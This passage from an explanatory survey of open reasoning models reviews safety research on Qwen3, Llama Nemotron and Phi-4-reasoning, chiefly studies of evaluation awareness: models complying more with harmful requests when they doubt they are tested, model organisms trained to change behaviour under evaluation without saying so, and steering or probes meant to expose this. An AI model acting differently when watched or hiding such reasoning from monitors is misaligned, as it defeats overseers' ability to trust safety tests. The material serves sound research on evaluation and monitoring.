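However, switching modes doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasoning. The training examples without reasoning covered different tasks from those with it, so the model may have learned different habits for each mode. With reasoning off, the model can also still work through a problem in its visible answer.

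In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined a training method in which a model learns to match a copy of itself that has seen the correct solution. In the mathematics experiments, the copy had reasoning on and the learner had it off. Most of the gain others had reported came from the learner picking up the habits of reasoning mode. The solution itself contributed little, since showing it to the copy barely changed the copy's predictions.

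### Does reasoning make the model more willing to do harm?

Researchers already knew that training a model on narrow harmful data, such as code with security flaws, can make it misbehave in unrelated settings, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Thought Crime*, by Chua, Betley, Taylor and Evans (June 2025), studied this effect in reasoning models. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3's reasoning switch to test whether reasoning could weaken a model's safety training even without harmful data.

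Four Qwen3 models responded to a set of harmful requests, both with reasoning switched on and with it switched off. GPT-4.1 scored each response from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful.

| Model | Harmful responses, reasoning on | Harmful responses, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.9% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.7% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14.1% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.1% | 7.6% |

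All four models gave harmful responses more often with reasoning on than with it off, and Qwen3-32B did so three times as often. Yan and colleagues read the chains of thought and found that the models often focused on how to fulfil a request, such as how to write a detailed tutorial, and overlooked whether they should. They identified three recurring shortcuts: seeking confirmation of a first answer instead of re-examining it, relying on familiar rules of thumb, and settling for partial compliance with the instructions. Across eight models from four families, inserting a sentence that committed the model to one of these shortcuts raised the rate of harmful responses by an average of about 10 percentage points.

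Fine-tuning the eight models on GSM8K, a set of harmless grade-school math word problems, also raised the rate, by about five points on average. The rate hardly changed when Yan and colleagues trained the models only to copy text from the same problems, so the reasoning in the solutions seems to matter more than exposure to mathematical text. The style of the reasoning mattered too. Training Qwen3-4B on solutions rewritten to include the three shortcuts raised its rate by 22 points, while training it on solutions of similar length rewritten to avoid them lowered the rate by 6.

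They also suggest that harder problems do more damage because they push a model towards shortcuts. The averages across the eight models fit this, but Qwen3-4B's rate rose by 12 points after training on simple arithmetic that required no chain of thought, and by only 9 after GSM8K.

Yan and colleagues used Qwen3-4B's activations to study how the switch affects refusals. They took the average difference between its activations on requests it refused and requests it fulfilled, and used this direction as a probe. With reasoning off, the probe could separate refusal from compliance at the empty block, before the model began its answer. With reasoning on, the two overlapped throughout the chain of thought. A second probe separated harmful requests from harmless ones in both modes, so the information that a request was harmful was still present when the model reasoned, but it was less clearly connected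 to a decision to refuse.

Some attention heads focused on the empty block when the model was about to answer a harmful request. Disabling these heads weakened the refusal signal at the block more than disabling randomly chosen heads did. The empty block therefore appears to help trigger refusals, which complicates the comparison between Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, because some of the difference may come from the block rather than the lack of reasoning. A model trained with a different kind of switch, or with none, might not become safer when it stops reasoning.

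### What happens when a model stops suspecting a test?

A safety test is less informative if awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) varied the strength of this awareness inside a model and measured whether its behaviour changed. The study covered Qwen3-32B with reasoning on, QwQ-32B, and the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1.

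Abdelnabi and Salem began with 2,587 pairs of harmful requests. In each pair, one request mentioned a plausible website or organisation, and the other mentioned an obviously invented one, such as an address containing the word "mock". They used a judge model to pick out two kinds of passages from each chain of thought: those about whether the user was testing the model, and those that only worked on the task. They then averaged the hidden states over each passage and trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds apart. The probe correctly classified 95.1% of held-out passages from Qwen3.

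They then edited the model's weights. In each layer, a matrix of weights helps process the hidden state, and each row of the matrix responds to a particular direction. The researchers found the 800 rows across the model that pointed most nearly in the probe's direction, and changed each one:

new row = old row + α × probe direction

Without edits, 13% of Qwen3's chains of thought on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, mentioned a possible test. A positive α raised this to 64%, and a negative α lowered it to zero. The probe's training data did not include HarmBench, so the direction also worked on requests that were not used to find it.

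To measure behaviour, Abdelnabi and Salem wrote 150 harmful tasks that required the model to call a tool, such as using a document generator to forge an academic transcript. Each task had a version with a real name, such as Stanford University, and one with an invented name. The table shows how often each model called the tool.

| Model | Edit | Real names | Invented names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 20.1% | 37.5% |
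| | less suspicion | 41.8% | 68.0% |
| | more suspicion | 22.2% | 42.2% |
| QwQ-32B | none | 36.2% | 69.7% |
| | less suspicion | 28.8% | 53.0% |
| | more suspicion | 56.3% | 85.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | none | 12.0% | 20.8% |
| | less suspicion | 9.4% | 15.4% |
| | more suspicion | 27.5% | 40.2% |

Every unedited model complied more often when the names were invented, which suggests that tests with obviously fictional details can make a model look more dangerous than it is in realistic settings. Editing the models to reduce their suspicion doubled Qwen3's compliance on tasks with real names but made the other two models comply less. Abdelnabi and Salem conclude that Qwen3's suspicion of a test had been holding back harmful behaviour, so an ordinary safety test could make the model look safer than it is.

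Another possible explanation is that the probe's direction partly represents refusal, so subtracting it would make the model comply more whatever it believed about being tested. Many of the passages that mentioned a test also mentioned refusing, as in "I should stay firm and refuse". Qwen3 carried out the task in only 14.5% of the cases that the suspicious passages came from, compared with 46.1% of the others. The edits that reduced suspicion could also be up to five times as strong as those that increased it, and may have done more general damage. The refusal explanation fits Qwen3 better than the other models, which complied more when the researchers added the same kind of direction. Comparing the edits with equally large ones in random directions would help to test these explanations.

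The measure of compliance was also narrow, because the researchers counted any tool call with content in it, even if the content carried a disclaimer. When a judge model instead assessed compliance on HarmBench and the original requests, the edits made no significant difference. The clearest lesson for comparing models is that three of the same size reacted differently, even though two came from the same developer and the third was built on that developer's base model.

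### Measuring suspicion the model does not express

A model may come close to writing that it suspects a test and then write something else. In 2026 Santiago Aranguri of Goodfire published a way to measure this, called a logit monitor. It uses logits, the raw scores a model converts into probabilities for the next token, to calculate how likely the model is to mention a test, whether or not it does.

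The researcher first chooses a sentence, such as "The user might be testing". At the end of each sentence in the chain of thought, the monitor adds the chosen sentence to the text and reads the probability the model assigns to each of its tokens in turn. Multiplying these gives the probability that the model would have written the whole sentence at that point:

P(sentence) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose the sentence has five tokens with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.05, which multiply to 0.0003. A researcher reading only the model's output would need to generate more than 3,000 continuations from that point, on average, to see the sentence once. The monitor computes its probability in a single pass. A prompt's overall score is the highest probability found at any point in any of its chains of thought.

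Aranguri compared this with the usual method, in which a judge model reads many chains of thought for the same prompt and counts how many mention a test. Both methods had to distinguish prompts in Fortress, a safety test covering national security and public safety, from ordinary conversations in WildChat, a collection of real user chats. Most of the experiments used Kimi K2.5, a very large open model. The logit monitor scored 0.79 with one chain of thought per prompt (chance is 0.5), while the judge's count levelled off at 0.75 even with 100 chains per prompt. The monitor scored 0.74 before the model had written any reasoning.

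With Qwen3-32B, too, the logit monitor did better with one chain of thought than the judge did with 100. Aranguri had chosen the sentence because Kimi K2.5 often used it, so the result does not depend on finding a phrase typical of Qwen3. The test on a second model also matters in practice because far more laboratories can run a 32-billion-parameter model than one the size of Kimi K2.5.

In Kimi K2.5, the monitor gave nearly the same score to chains of thought from the same prompt, whether or not they mentioned a test. Aranguri therefore proposes treating suspicion as a property of the prompt, which the model only sometimes puts into words. Designing realistic tests would then take less compute, since a researcher could score a draft prompt without generating any reasoning.

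Fortress and WildChat differ in subject as well as in whether they are tests, so the monitor may partly detect dangerous topics. A second task avoids some of this problem by comparing only Fortress prompts. The monitor had to predict which of them would lead the model to mention a test in at least one of 100 attempts. It again did better with far fewer chains of thought, on both Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-32B. But this task takes the model's own statements as the truth. If a model recognised tests but had learned never to say so, it might assign a low probability to any sentence mentioning a test, and the monitor would miss it. Probes of the model's hidden states might still work.

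### Qwen-Scope: ready-made sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train. In May 2026 the Qwen team published a large set of them for its own models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers three Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion, 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, and four from the later Qwen3.5 series.

The team trained two autoencoders for every layer of each model, 544 in all. Each has between about 32,000 and 128,000 features and allows either 50 or 100 of them to be active on a token. The autoencoders work on the residual stream, the running total to which each part of the network adds its output.

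Qwen-Scope spares other researchers the work of collecting activations and training a separate autoencoder for every layer. Even for three small Qwen3 models, a separate group at Alibaba used 14 data-centre graphics processors to train autoencoders, and covered only the first nine layers of the largest, Qwen3-8B (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*). Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b* page offers the autoencoders for one of the Qwen-Scope models in a form ready to load, and Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring model features, lets people browse some of them without running the model.

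The Qwen team demonstrated several uses, two of which bear directly on safety. The first was a detector for toxic text. For each feature, the team calculated how much more often it was active in toxic examples than in clean ones:

Δ = share of toxic examples with the feature active − share of clean examples with it active

It picked the few features with the largest differences and flagged any new text that activated at least one of them. In English, this rule achieved an F1 score above 0.90 with both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. (F1 combines the share of toxic texts a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct; 1 is perfect.) Using a tenth of the labelled examples gave about 99% of the full performance. Features found in English also worked fairly well in Russian and French, but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic. Some of these features may respond to offensive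 words more than to hostile meaning, as Ma and colleagues' work on reasoning features would suggest.

The second use was to find gaps in safety training. The team listed features related to safety, checked which ones a set of training examples never activated, and had a language model write new examples aimed at those features. The team kept only the examples that activated the intended feature. The table compares versions of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on different sets of safety data. Accuracy is the average success rate on harmful requests, which the model should refuse, and harmless ones, which it should answer.

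| Safety data | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 existing examples | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing and 4,000 synthetic, without targeting | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 existing and 4,000 aimed at missing features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 existing examples | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

*Qwen-Scope* emphasises that 8,000 examples came close to the accuracy of 120,000. But the whole improvement came from the model refusing fewer harmless requests, and slightly more harmful requests succeeded than with either of the other sets of 8,000 examples. Reducing overcaution is useful, but these figures do not show that the method made the model harder to misuse.

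The team also found features linked to endless repetition, the fault that had troubled users of R1. Strengthening these features made Qwen3-8B repeat itself, and suppressing them reduced the repetition. They were also active when the model repeated a question at the user's request, so removing them could have damaged normal behaviour. Instead, the team strengthened them to produce repetitive examples and included one in each group of attempts during reinforcement learning, so that the model would learn to avoid repeating itself endlessly.

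Qwen-Scope is less useful for studying reasoning than its size suggests. Six of its seven models are base models, which haven't had the training that teaches Qwen3 to reason at length, refuse requests or switch modes. The only one that isn't a base model belongs to the Qwen3.5 series. An autoencoder trained on a base model may still describe much of what happens in the finished model, but it may lack features that later training created. Partly for this reason, He et al. trained their autoencoders on the finished Qwen3 models, though they used educational web pages rather than chains of thought. Qwen-Scope also leaves out Qwen3-32B, the model used in both studies of suspicion.

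Some teams therefore still train their own autoencoders. *REINS* (2026), which uses autoencoder features to strengthen refusals, trained new ones for two Qwen3.5 base models, only the smaller of which is included in Qwen-Scope. Its training data also included examples from safety datasets, whereas Qwen used a sample of its own pretraining data. Outsiders cannot reproduce Qwen's training exactly because that data is private. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also points out that the Qwen team did not specify the cut-off it used to exclude unusually large activations.

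### What researchers cannot check

Qwen released base versions of smaller Qwen3 models but not of Qwen3-32B, so researchers cannot check whether the 32B model already tended to treat prompts as possible tests before its reasoning training.

Qwen has also kept its training data private. It says it pretrained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, and that part of the data came from earlier Qwen models. One phase of about 5 trillion tokens contained extra material on science, code and reasoning, so even a Qwen3 base model has been trained on some reasoning. Nobody outside the company can search the data for a particular test question. This lack of access also affects later models, since Ai2 used Qwen3 to produce some of OLMo 3's training data.

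The missing data makes it hard to tell where a behaviour came from. QwQ-32B generated the solutions first used to train Qwen3's largest models to reason, and Abdelnabi and Salem found that QwQ-32B's reasoning also often included speculation about whether the user was testing it. Qwen3 might have acquired this behaviour from those solutions, its pretraining data or reinforcement learning.

Most Qwen3 models that a small laboratory can run are distilled, so differences between sizes may come from training instead. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, turning reasoning on raised the rate of harmful responses by 6 to 8 points in the three distilled models, but by more than 15 in Qwen3-32B, the only one that had gone through all four training stages. The larger effect might come from the model's size, its own reinforcement learning or chance. Testing more sizes would not settle which, because every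 smaller Qwen3 model is distilled.

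## Llama Nemotron and Phi-4-reasoning: mid-sized American models

The American companies NVIDIA and Microsoft also released reasoning models in the spring of 2025 that a small laboratory could run. Each company started with an existing ordinary model and trained it to reason mainly by imitating another model. NVIDIA's Llama Nemotron was trained to imitate R1, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning to imitate o3-mini, a closed OpenAI model. Nemotron became the basis for a series of experiments on evaluation awareness, but safety researchers have made little use of Phi-4-reasoning.

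### How NVIDIA made Nemotron

NVIDIA's technical report, *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), describes three models derived from Meta's Llama 3 series: Nano (8 billion parameters), Super (49 billion) and Ultra (253 billion). Super, the most important of the three for safety research, began as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, as did DeepSeek's largest distilled model.

NVIDIA wanted Super to run efficiently on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor. For each layer of the Llama model, it trained several replacements that needed less computation to imitate the original layer. Some had a narrower feed-forward network, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, and others had no attention. A solver picked one version of each layer to get the fastest model within set limits on memory and delay. NVIDIA trained the assembled model on a further 40 billion tokens to recover lost quality. On one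 H100, the result handled five times as much text per second as the original. Steering vectors work on such a model as on any other, but some of its layers have no attention heads to study in the way *Thought Anchors* does.

Fine-tuning then taught the model to reason, and to answer without reasoning when told to. Users switch reasoning on or off by putting "detailed thinking on" or "detailed thinking off" in the system prompt. NVIDIA says its models are the first open ones with such a switch.

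The dataset for this stage has about 33 million examples. *Llama-Nemotron* divides most of them by subject and mode:

| Subject | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2,225,427 | 19,840,970 |
| Code | 991,706 | 9,117,177 |
| Science | 708,920 | 0 |
| Chat | 8,574 | 31,218 |

R1 wrote the responses with reasoning in all four subjects, about 3.9 million in total, or 12% of the dataset. Llama and Qwen models wrote those without reasoning. NVIDIA kept only the math solutions that reached the expected answer, and used a reward model to select R1's chat responses. For science questions with no known answer, it treated R1's most common answer as correct. The dataset also has about 88,000 examples on instruction following and safety.

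Many of the training examples without reasoning reuse prompts from the reasoning set, so Nemotron's two modes learned from more similar tasks than Qwen3's did. But different models wrote the responses for each mode. If Nemotron refuses more requests with reasoning off, the missing chain of thought might be the cause, or Nemotron might be imitating Llama's responses in that mode and R1's with reasoning on.

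NVIDIA published its training code and the post-training dataset, which it describes as complete. This is more than DeepSeek or Qwen released, though Meta has kept Llama's pretraining data private. NVIDIA fine-tuned Super on an earlier version of the dataset than the other two sizes, and attributes Super's weaker coding to this. The published examples may therefore not exactly match Super's training data, which would make it harder to trace the model's behaviour to them.

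Only Ultra had reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, which took it past R1, its teacher, on a test of graduate-level science. Super had only shorter reinforcement learning runs for instruction following and chat. It scored 67.5% on AIME 2024 with reasoning on and 16.7% with it off. DeepSeek's distilled model with the same starting point scored 70.0%. Like R1's distilled models, Super is poorly suited to studying how reinforcement learning creates reasoning habits.

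### Training a model to notice tests

Abdelnabi and Salem's experiments on Qwen3 left open whether their vector for test awareness also affected refusal, because harmful requests tend to provoke both. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin, Marks and Nanda (2025) removed the harmful requests. They trained Nemotron Super to have a harmless habit that depends on whether the model is under evaluation, then tried to switch the habit off by steering.

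The habit was writing type hints in Python code. A type hint is an optional note about what kind of value a function takes or returns. A function computes the same thing whether it begins with `def area(radius):` or `def area(radius: float) -> float:`. Researchers can count type hints automatically, and safety training gives a model no obvious reason to avoid them. Kroiz, Kocher and Hua describe this separation from safety training as the design's main attraction in *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?*.

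In the first of two training stages, Hua and colleagues continued the model's pretraining on invented documents about its behavior, a method known as synthetic document fine-tuning. According to the documents, the model writes type hints only during evaluation and uses emojis only with real users. The documents also described any conversation involving Wood Labs, a fictional evaluation company, as an evaluation, whatever else the prompt suggests.

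Kroiz and colleagues observed that after the first stage, the model often failed to treat a conversation as a test when the system prompt mentioned Wood Labs but the user's message suggested that the model was already deployed. A second stage strengthened the habit through expert iteration, in which the model writes many responses, the researchers keep those that show the intended behaviour, and the model trains on them. Hua and colleagues used this method to teach the model to write type hints in evaluations.

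Wood Labs represents a clue that a tester cannot remove. A real evaluator might invent a convincing user and task, and the model might still recognise the test from some detail nobody thought to change. In the experiment, the researchers know the detail and can check whether steering overcomes it.

The steering vector comes from pairs of short prompts, in which one prompt says something like "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, rebuilt the vector from the same 16 pairs by difference of means, subtracting the evaluation prompts' average activation at the last token from the deployment prompts' average. Adding the vector therefore pushes the model towards acting as if deployed. In Hua and colleagues' experiments, steering towards deployment suppressed the type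 hints even when the prompt contained the Wood Labs cue.

The most important control is that Hua and colleagues computed the vector on the original Nemotron, before either stage of training, when the model had learned nothing about Wood Labs or any connection between evaluation and type hints. A vector from the trained model might have done little more than suppress type hints. The result suggests that the new habit relied on a distinction between evaluation and deployment that the model already had. Using the original model also matches the position of a real evaluator, who may have an earlier checkpoint but doesn't know what the finished model does differently under test.

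However, an AI evaluator sounds more formal than a real user, and type hints are a mark of careful, professional code, so the vector might simply make the model's style more casual. A later study checks for this by testing the same vector on a habit unrelated to formality.

### Does the behaviour need the words?

Kroiz and colleagues used Nemotron's reasoning switch to test whether the model writes type hints only after writing that it is under evaluation. If it does, a monitor that reads the chain of thought will catch it. They took the model as it was after the first stage of training and gave it coding questions, with prompts that ranged from clearly deployment to clearly evaluation.

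Even without a chain of thought, the model used more type hints when the prompts suggested evaluation. Urging it to think carefully about which situation it was in had more effect when reasoning was on. Steering moved the rate of type hints in the intended direction with reasoning on or off.

The switch was unreliable. About 17% of the responses that should have had no reasoning contained some, and Kroiz and colleagues had to discard them. Nearly all of these came from prompts with the added sentence. When they tried stronger versions of that sentence, they had to discard 60%. Keeping only the responses in which the model followed the instruction could bias the comparison. They recommend preventing the model from producing the token that opens a chain of thought. Qwen3's empty block addresses the same problem.

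Kroiz and colleagues also tried to find when the model recognises a test. They tracked how likely it was to write "evaluation" or "deployed" next, with "banana" as a control, and found sudden spikes rather than a gradual rise. (Aranguri later got a useful signal from Kimi K2.5 by scoring a whole sentence instead of single words.) They then used the method of *Thought Anchors* to generate 50 continuations from each of seven points in two chains of thought. When the prompt openly mentioned an evaluation, continuations from even the early points often mentioned it too, whereas continuations rarely mentioned one when the user message was neutral. Two examples are too few to show a pattern, and they present this part of the work as exploratory.

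In 2026 Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, kept the reasoning and removed only the statements about evaluation. They used a Nemotron model organism with the type-hint habit, and resampled its chain of thought until their detector found no such statement. Because the model writes every replacement itself, the text stays close to what it might have written anyway. They then measured the type-hint gap:

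type-hint gap = rate of type hints in evaluation-like contexts − rate in matched deployment-like contexts

| Model organism | Gap with no detected statement about evaluation |
|---|---|
| Nemotron | +7.0% |
| A smaller Qwen3.5 model | +65.3% |

Both models still added type hints when their chains of thought did not mention a test. The ninefold difference between them is harder to interpret. Qwen3.5 might be better at acting on a suspicion it does not state, or training might have given it a stronger habit. A chain of thought can also lead to type hints without mentioning a test, for instance by focusing on professional coding standards. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from written reasoning that a more suspicious reader would notice.

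*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tries to separate recognising a test from acting on it. It splits the steering direction of an evaluation-aware model organism into one part for the situation and another for the choice of action. Steering with the situation part increased the evaluation behaviour without a proportional increase in statements about evaluation. Further experiments combined steering with removing part of the activation, and suggested that these statements strengthen the behaviour once they appear. If so, deleting the statements would weaken the behaviour without removing its cause, which is consistent with the gap that remained in Montoya and colleagues' experiment.

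### A marker that works outside coding

Type hints are useful only in coding tasks, and Wood Labs is a cue that the researchers planted. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid both limits, using Qwen3.5-27B instead of Nemotron. They invented a company whose models add the section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5 on about 164,000 documents describing these models.

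The model learned to write the sign, but it first reasoned at length about whether it should. So the researchers had DeepSeek V4 Pro edit that discussion out of the chains of thought, then trained the model with SFT and DPO to prefer the edited versions to the originals. Afterwards it almost never wrote that the user might be testing it, although on some knowledge benchmarks it still wrote in up to 20% of responses that a question looked like a test question.

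The table shows how often the sign appeared on four datasets. The system prompt always identified the model as one of the fictional company's models. MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard test knowledge and reasoning, HarmBench contains harmful requests, and WildChat contains real conversations. The last two columns use the vector computed on the original Qwen3.5 from Hua and colleagues' 16 pairs.

| Dataset | No intervention | Told it is an evaluation | Told it is not | Steered towards evaluation | Steered towards deployment |
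|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 90.6% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 63.2% | 83.3% | 0.9% | 62.6% | 37.9% |
| HarmBench | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% | 40.8% | 0.2% |
| WildChat | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% | 37.5% | 0.9% |

These figures largely resolve the worry about formality, because the vector changed how often the section sign appeared, and that sign has nothing to do with professional style. The effect also held on a different model family. Steering nearly eliminated the sign on HarmBench and WildChat but left it in nine out of ten answers to MMLU, where the multiple-choice format makes it obvious that the model is being tested. Telling the model that the conversation was not an evaluation worked far better. This would help little with Hua and colleagues' model, which was trained on documents saying to trust the Wood Labs cue over everything else, and a real model might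 likewise disregard what its testers tell it.

The sign mostly tracks whether a prompt looks like an exam. Across 3,176 prompts, it tended to appear where the original Qwen3.5's response described the prompt as a test question (a rank correlation of 0.42). It had almost no correlation with suspicion about the user's motives in those responses (−0.09). On HarmBench, such suspicion appeared in 14% of the original model's responses, but the sign appeared in only 5%. The sign also hardly ever appeared in tasks where the model acts as an agent, even when the prompt was explicitly labeled an evaluation. It is therefore least informative about hidden awareness on the tests that safety researchers most want to interpret.

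### A vector that steers may not detect

A direction built from 16 pairs of prompts can change behaviour, so it might also reveal when a model has silently recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues checked whether it could predict the section sign from activations recorded before the sign appeared. With activations from just before the model began to reason, the direction's median score across four datasets was 0.49, about chance. Probes trained on chains of thought in which the original model had expressed awareness of being tested did better, with a best median of 0.66. The Jacobian lens, which translates activations into the words they make more likely, was the strongest of the three kinds of method they tried, reaching 0.72.

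Such scores can easily mislead. The vector scored 0.93 on BIG-Bench Hard, but the prompts in that dataset begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the sign almost perfectly. A probe could therefore score well without detecting any belief about being tested.

Montoya and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained probes on evaluation and deployment prompts unrelated to coding, then applied them to coding responses whose reasoning never mentioned evaluation. The probes scored 0.81 on Nemotron and 0.71 on Qwen3.5. But they built their contexts to resemble either evaluation or deployment, while Donnelly and colleagues asked whether the model itself would react to a particular prompt. The coding responses could also contain the type hints themselves, which may have helped the probes. Donnelly and colleagues' task, in which they read the activations before the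 sign appeared, is closer to the problem a real monitor would face.

Results on the unmodified Nemotron also give reason for caution. Heidari and colleagues used the vector to separate WildChat conversations from MASK, a test of honesty. At the last prompt token, it scored about 0.8 in Nemotron's earliest layers and around chance in later layers. Averaging over all tokens recovered some of the signal in the middle layers. The signal in the earliest layers may reflect only differences in wording between the two datasets.

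Nemotron also voiced its awareness less often than the other five models in the study, which came from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Gemma 4 families. A judge model found even a weak sign of it in only five of 3,000 responses (0.17%). The vector predicted these cases no better than a random direction did, but five cases are too few to show much about Nemotron. Heidari and colleagues left Nemotron out of their steering experiments to save compute. They preferred Qwen3, which came in several sizes, and OLMo 3, which also had checkpoints from each stage of training.

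### How Microsoft made Phi-4-reasoning

Microsoft's model is less than a third the size of Nemotron Super. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions with 14 billion parameters each. Microsoft made Phi-4-reasoning by fine-tuning Phi-4, an ordinary model, on long worked solutions, then added a short stage of reinforcement learning to make Phi-4-reasoning-plus. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists two smaller relatives, including a 3.8-billion-parameter model that Microsoft trained in more stages.

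For the fine-tuning, Microsoft collected more than 1.4 million prompts in mathematics, science, code and safety, looking for problems at the edge of Phi-4's ability. Where a problem had no known answer, Microsoft took the most common answer from a stronger model and checked how often a weaker model gave the same answer. OpenAI's o3-mini then wrote the reasoning and the answers. Microsoft found that R1 was about as good a teacher as o3-mini at its medium setting, but o3-mini used fewer tokens, and its high setting produced better student models.

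The reinforcement learning used DeepSeek's algorithm and only mathematical problems. Microsoft kept the checkpoint after 90 steps, when the model had seen about 6,000 problems and made eight attempts at each. Unlike R1's accuracy reward, this one depended on length as well as on whether the answer was right. A correct answer earned the full reward of 1 up to 25,600 tokens, and less beyond that:

reward for a correct answer = 0.5 + 0.25 × (1 + cos πρ)

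Here ρ rises from 0 at 25,600 tokens to 1 at the limit of 31,744. For a correct answer of 28,672 tokens, ρ is 0.5 and the reward is 0.75. Very short wrong answers were penalised most, with a reward close to −1 that rose to −0.5 at about 3,700 tokens. Separate terms penalised repetition and faulty formatting.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 74.6% | 63.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 81.3% | 78.0% |
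| DeepSeek-R1, as Microsoft measured it | 78.7% | 70.4% |

Phi-4-reasoning-plus also wrote about 1.5 times as many tokens as Phi-4-reasoning. On several tasks outside mathematics, such as planning a calendar or reading a maze, the extra length did not improve accuracy. The long, hesitant chains of thought in Phi-4-reasoning-plus may not be a sign of care, because training directly rewarded some of their length.

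Abdin and colleagues also measured how much such scores vary by chance. Across 50 runs on AIME 2025, DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distilled model scored from 30% to 70%. Even averages of five runs could differ by 5 to 10 points, more than many of the gaps developers report between models.

Phi-4-reasoning's safety training is its most unusual part for anyone reading its chain of thought. Microsoft had o3-mini write responses to safety prompts that included detailed guidelines. It then removed the guidelines from the prompts before training Phi-4-reasoning on the responses, so that the model would learn to follow the guidelines without being shown them. The trained model tends to recite versions of them in its chain of thought. Microsoft also trained it not to reveal the guidelines or the chain of thought in its answers, and acknowledged that how the recitation affects safety was still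 a research question.

This complicates two kinds of study. The model may be repeating a memorised rule when its chain of thought mentions avoiding harm, rather than working towards a decision. And if the answer leaves out an influence that the chain of thought mentioned, Microsoft's training in confidentiality may be the reason, so a planted-hint test would have to score the chain of thought and the answer separately.

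### Why safety researchers made little use of it

Phi-4-reasoning appears in comparisons of how well models reason, but hardly at all in the safety and interpretability literature. Heidari and colleagues studied evaluation awareness in four families of open models, but did not include Phi. No published work on Phi-4-reasoning has been nearly as influential as Hua and colleagues' experiment on Nemotron.

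Safety researchers most likely made little use of Phi-4-reasoning because Qwen3 came out in the same month. Qwen3-14B is about as large and scored between the two Phi models on AIME 2024, and Qwen3 also had a reasoning switch and came in other sizes. A laboratory that had set up its experiment for Qwen3 had little to gain from adding a model that offered neither. Size cannot be the reason, since Phi-4-reasoning is well within the range that the CSET survey found most common in research, and neither can weak performance.

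Microsoft's training method may also have discouraged some uses of Phi-4-reasoning. Every fine-tuning example carried the same system message, which told the model to reason in one section and give its solution in another. Microsoft tried varying the message, which made the model more robust to unfamiliar ones but slightly lowered its scores under the standard one, so it kept the fixed version. Safety tests that set a role or a goal in the system prompt would therefore run the model under conditions it was not trained on.

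Phi-4-reasoning's teacher, o3-mini, is also closed, so researchers cannot download it to examine how it works. Microsoft drew some of the model's prompts from licensed collections. By contrast, a researcher who finds an odd habit in Nemotron's reasoning can look for it in R1 or in the examples that NVIDIA published.

Even so, researchers could use the model to compare how imitation and reinforcement learning affect safety, which they cannot do with Qwen3's small models. Phi-4 is the network before reasoning training, Phi-4-reasoning is the same network after imitation, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus is the network after reinforcement learning as well. Microsoft's own results give some indication of what a comparison might show. On Toxigen, a test of recognising toxic language, Phi-4 correctly identified 72.6% of toxic statements, Phi-4-reasoning 86.7% and Phi-4-reasoning-plus 77.3%. Accuracy on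 neutral statements moved the other way, from 90.0% to 84.7% and back to 90.5%. Ninety steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics alone seem to have undone much of the change that imitation had made to a safety-related judgement.

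## gpt-oss: a chain of thought the developer says it did not train directly

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. It had kept the full chains of thought of its earlier reasoning models private, so outsiders could now read one of its models' reasoning in full for the first time. OpenAI also said that it had not trained that reasoning directly. If this is right, gpt-oss avoids a problem with studying other models, whose chains of thought may show no sign of bad intentions only because training removed the signs.

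### Two models that each fit on one processor

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the figures below. The AIME scores are for answers without tools at three levels of reasoning effort.

| | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 20.9 billion | 116.8 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 3.6 billion | 5.1 billion |
| Layers | 24 | 36 |
| Memory needed | 16 GB | 80 GB |
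| AIME 2024, low effort | 42.1% | 56.3% |
| AIME 2024, medium effort | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| AIME 2024, high effort | 92.1% | 95.8% |

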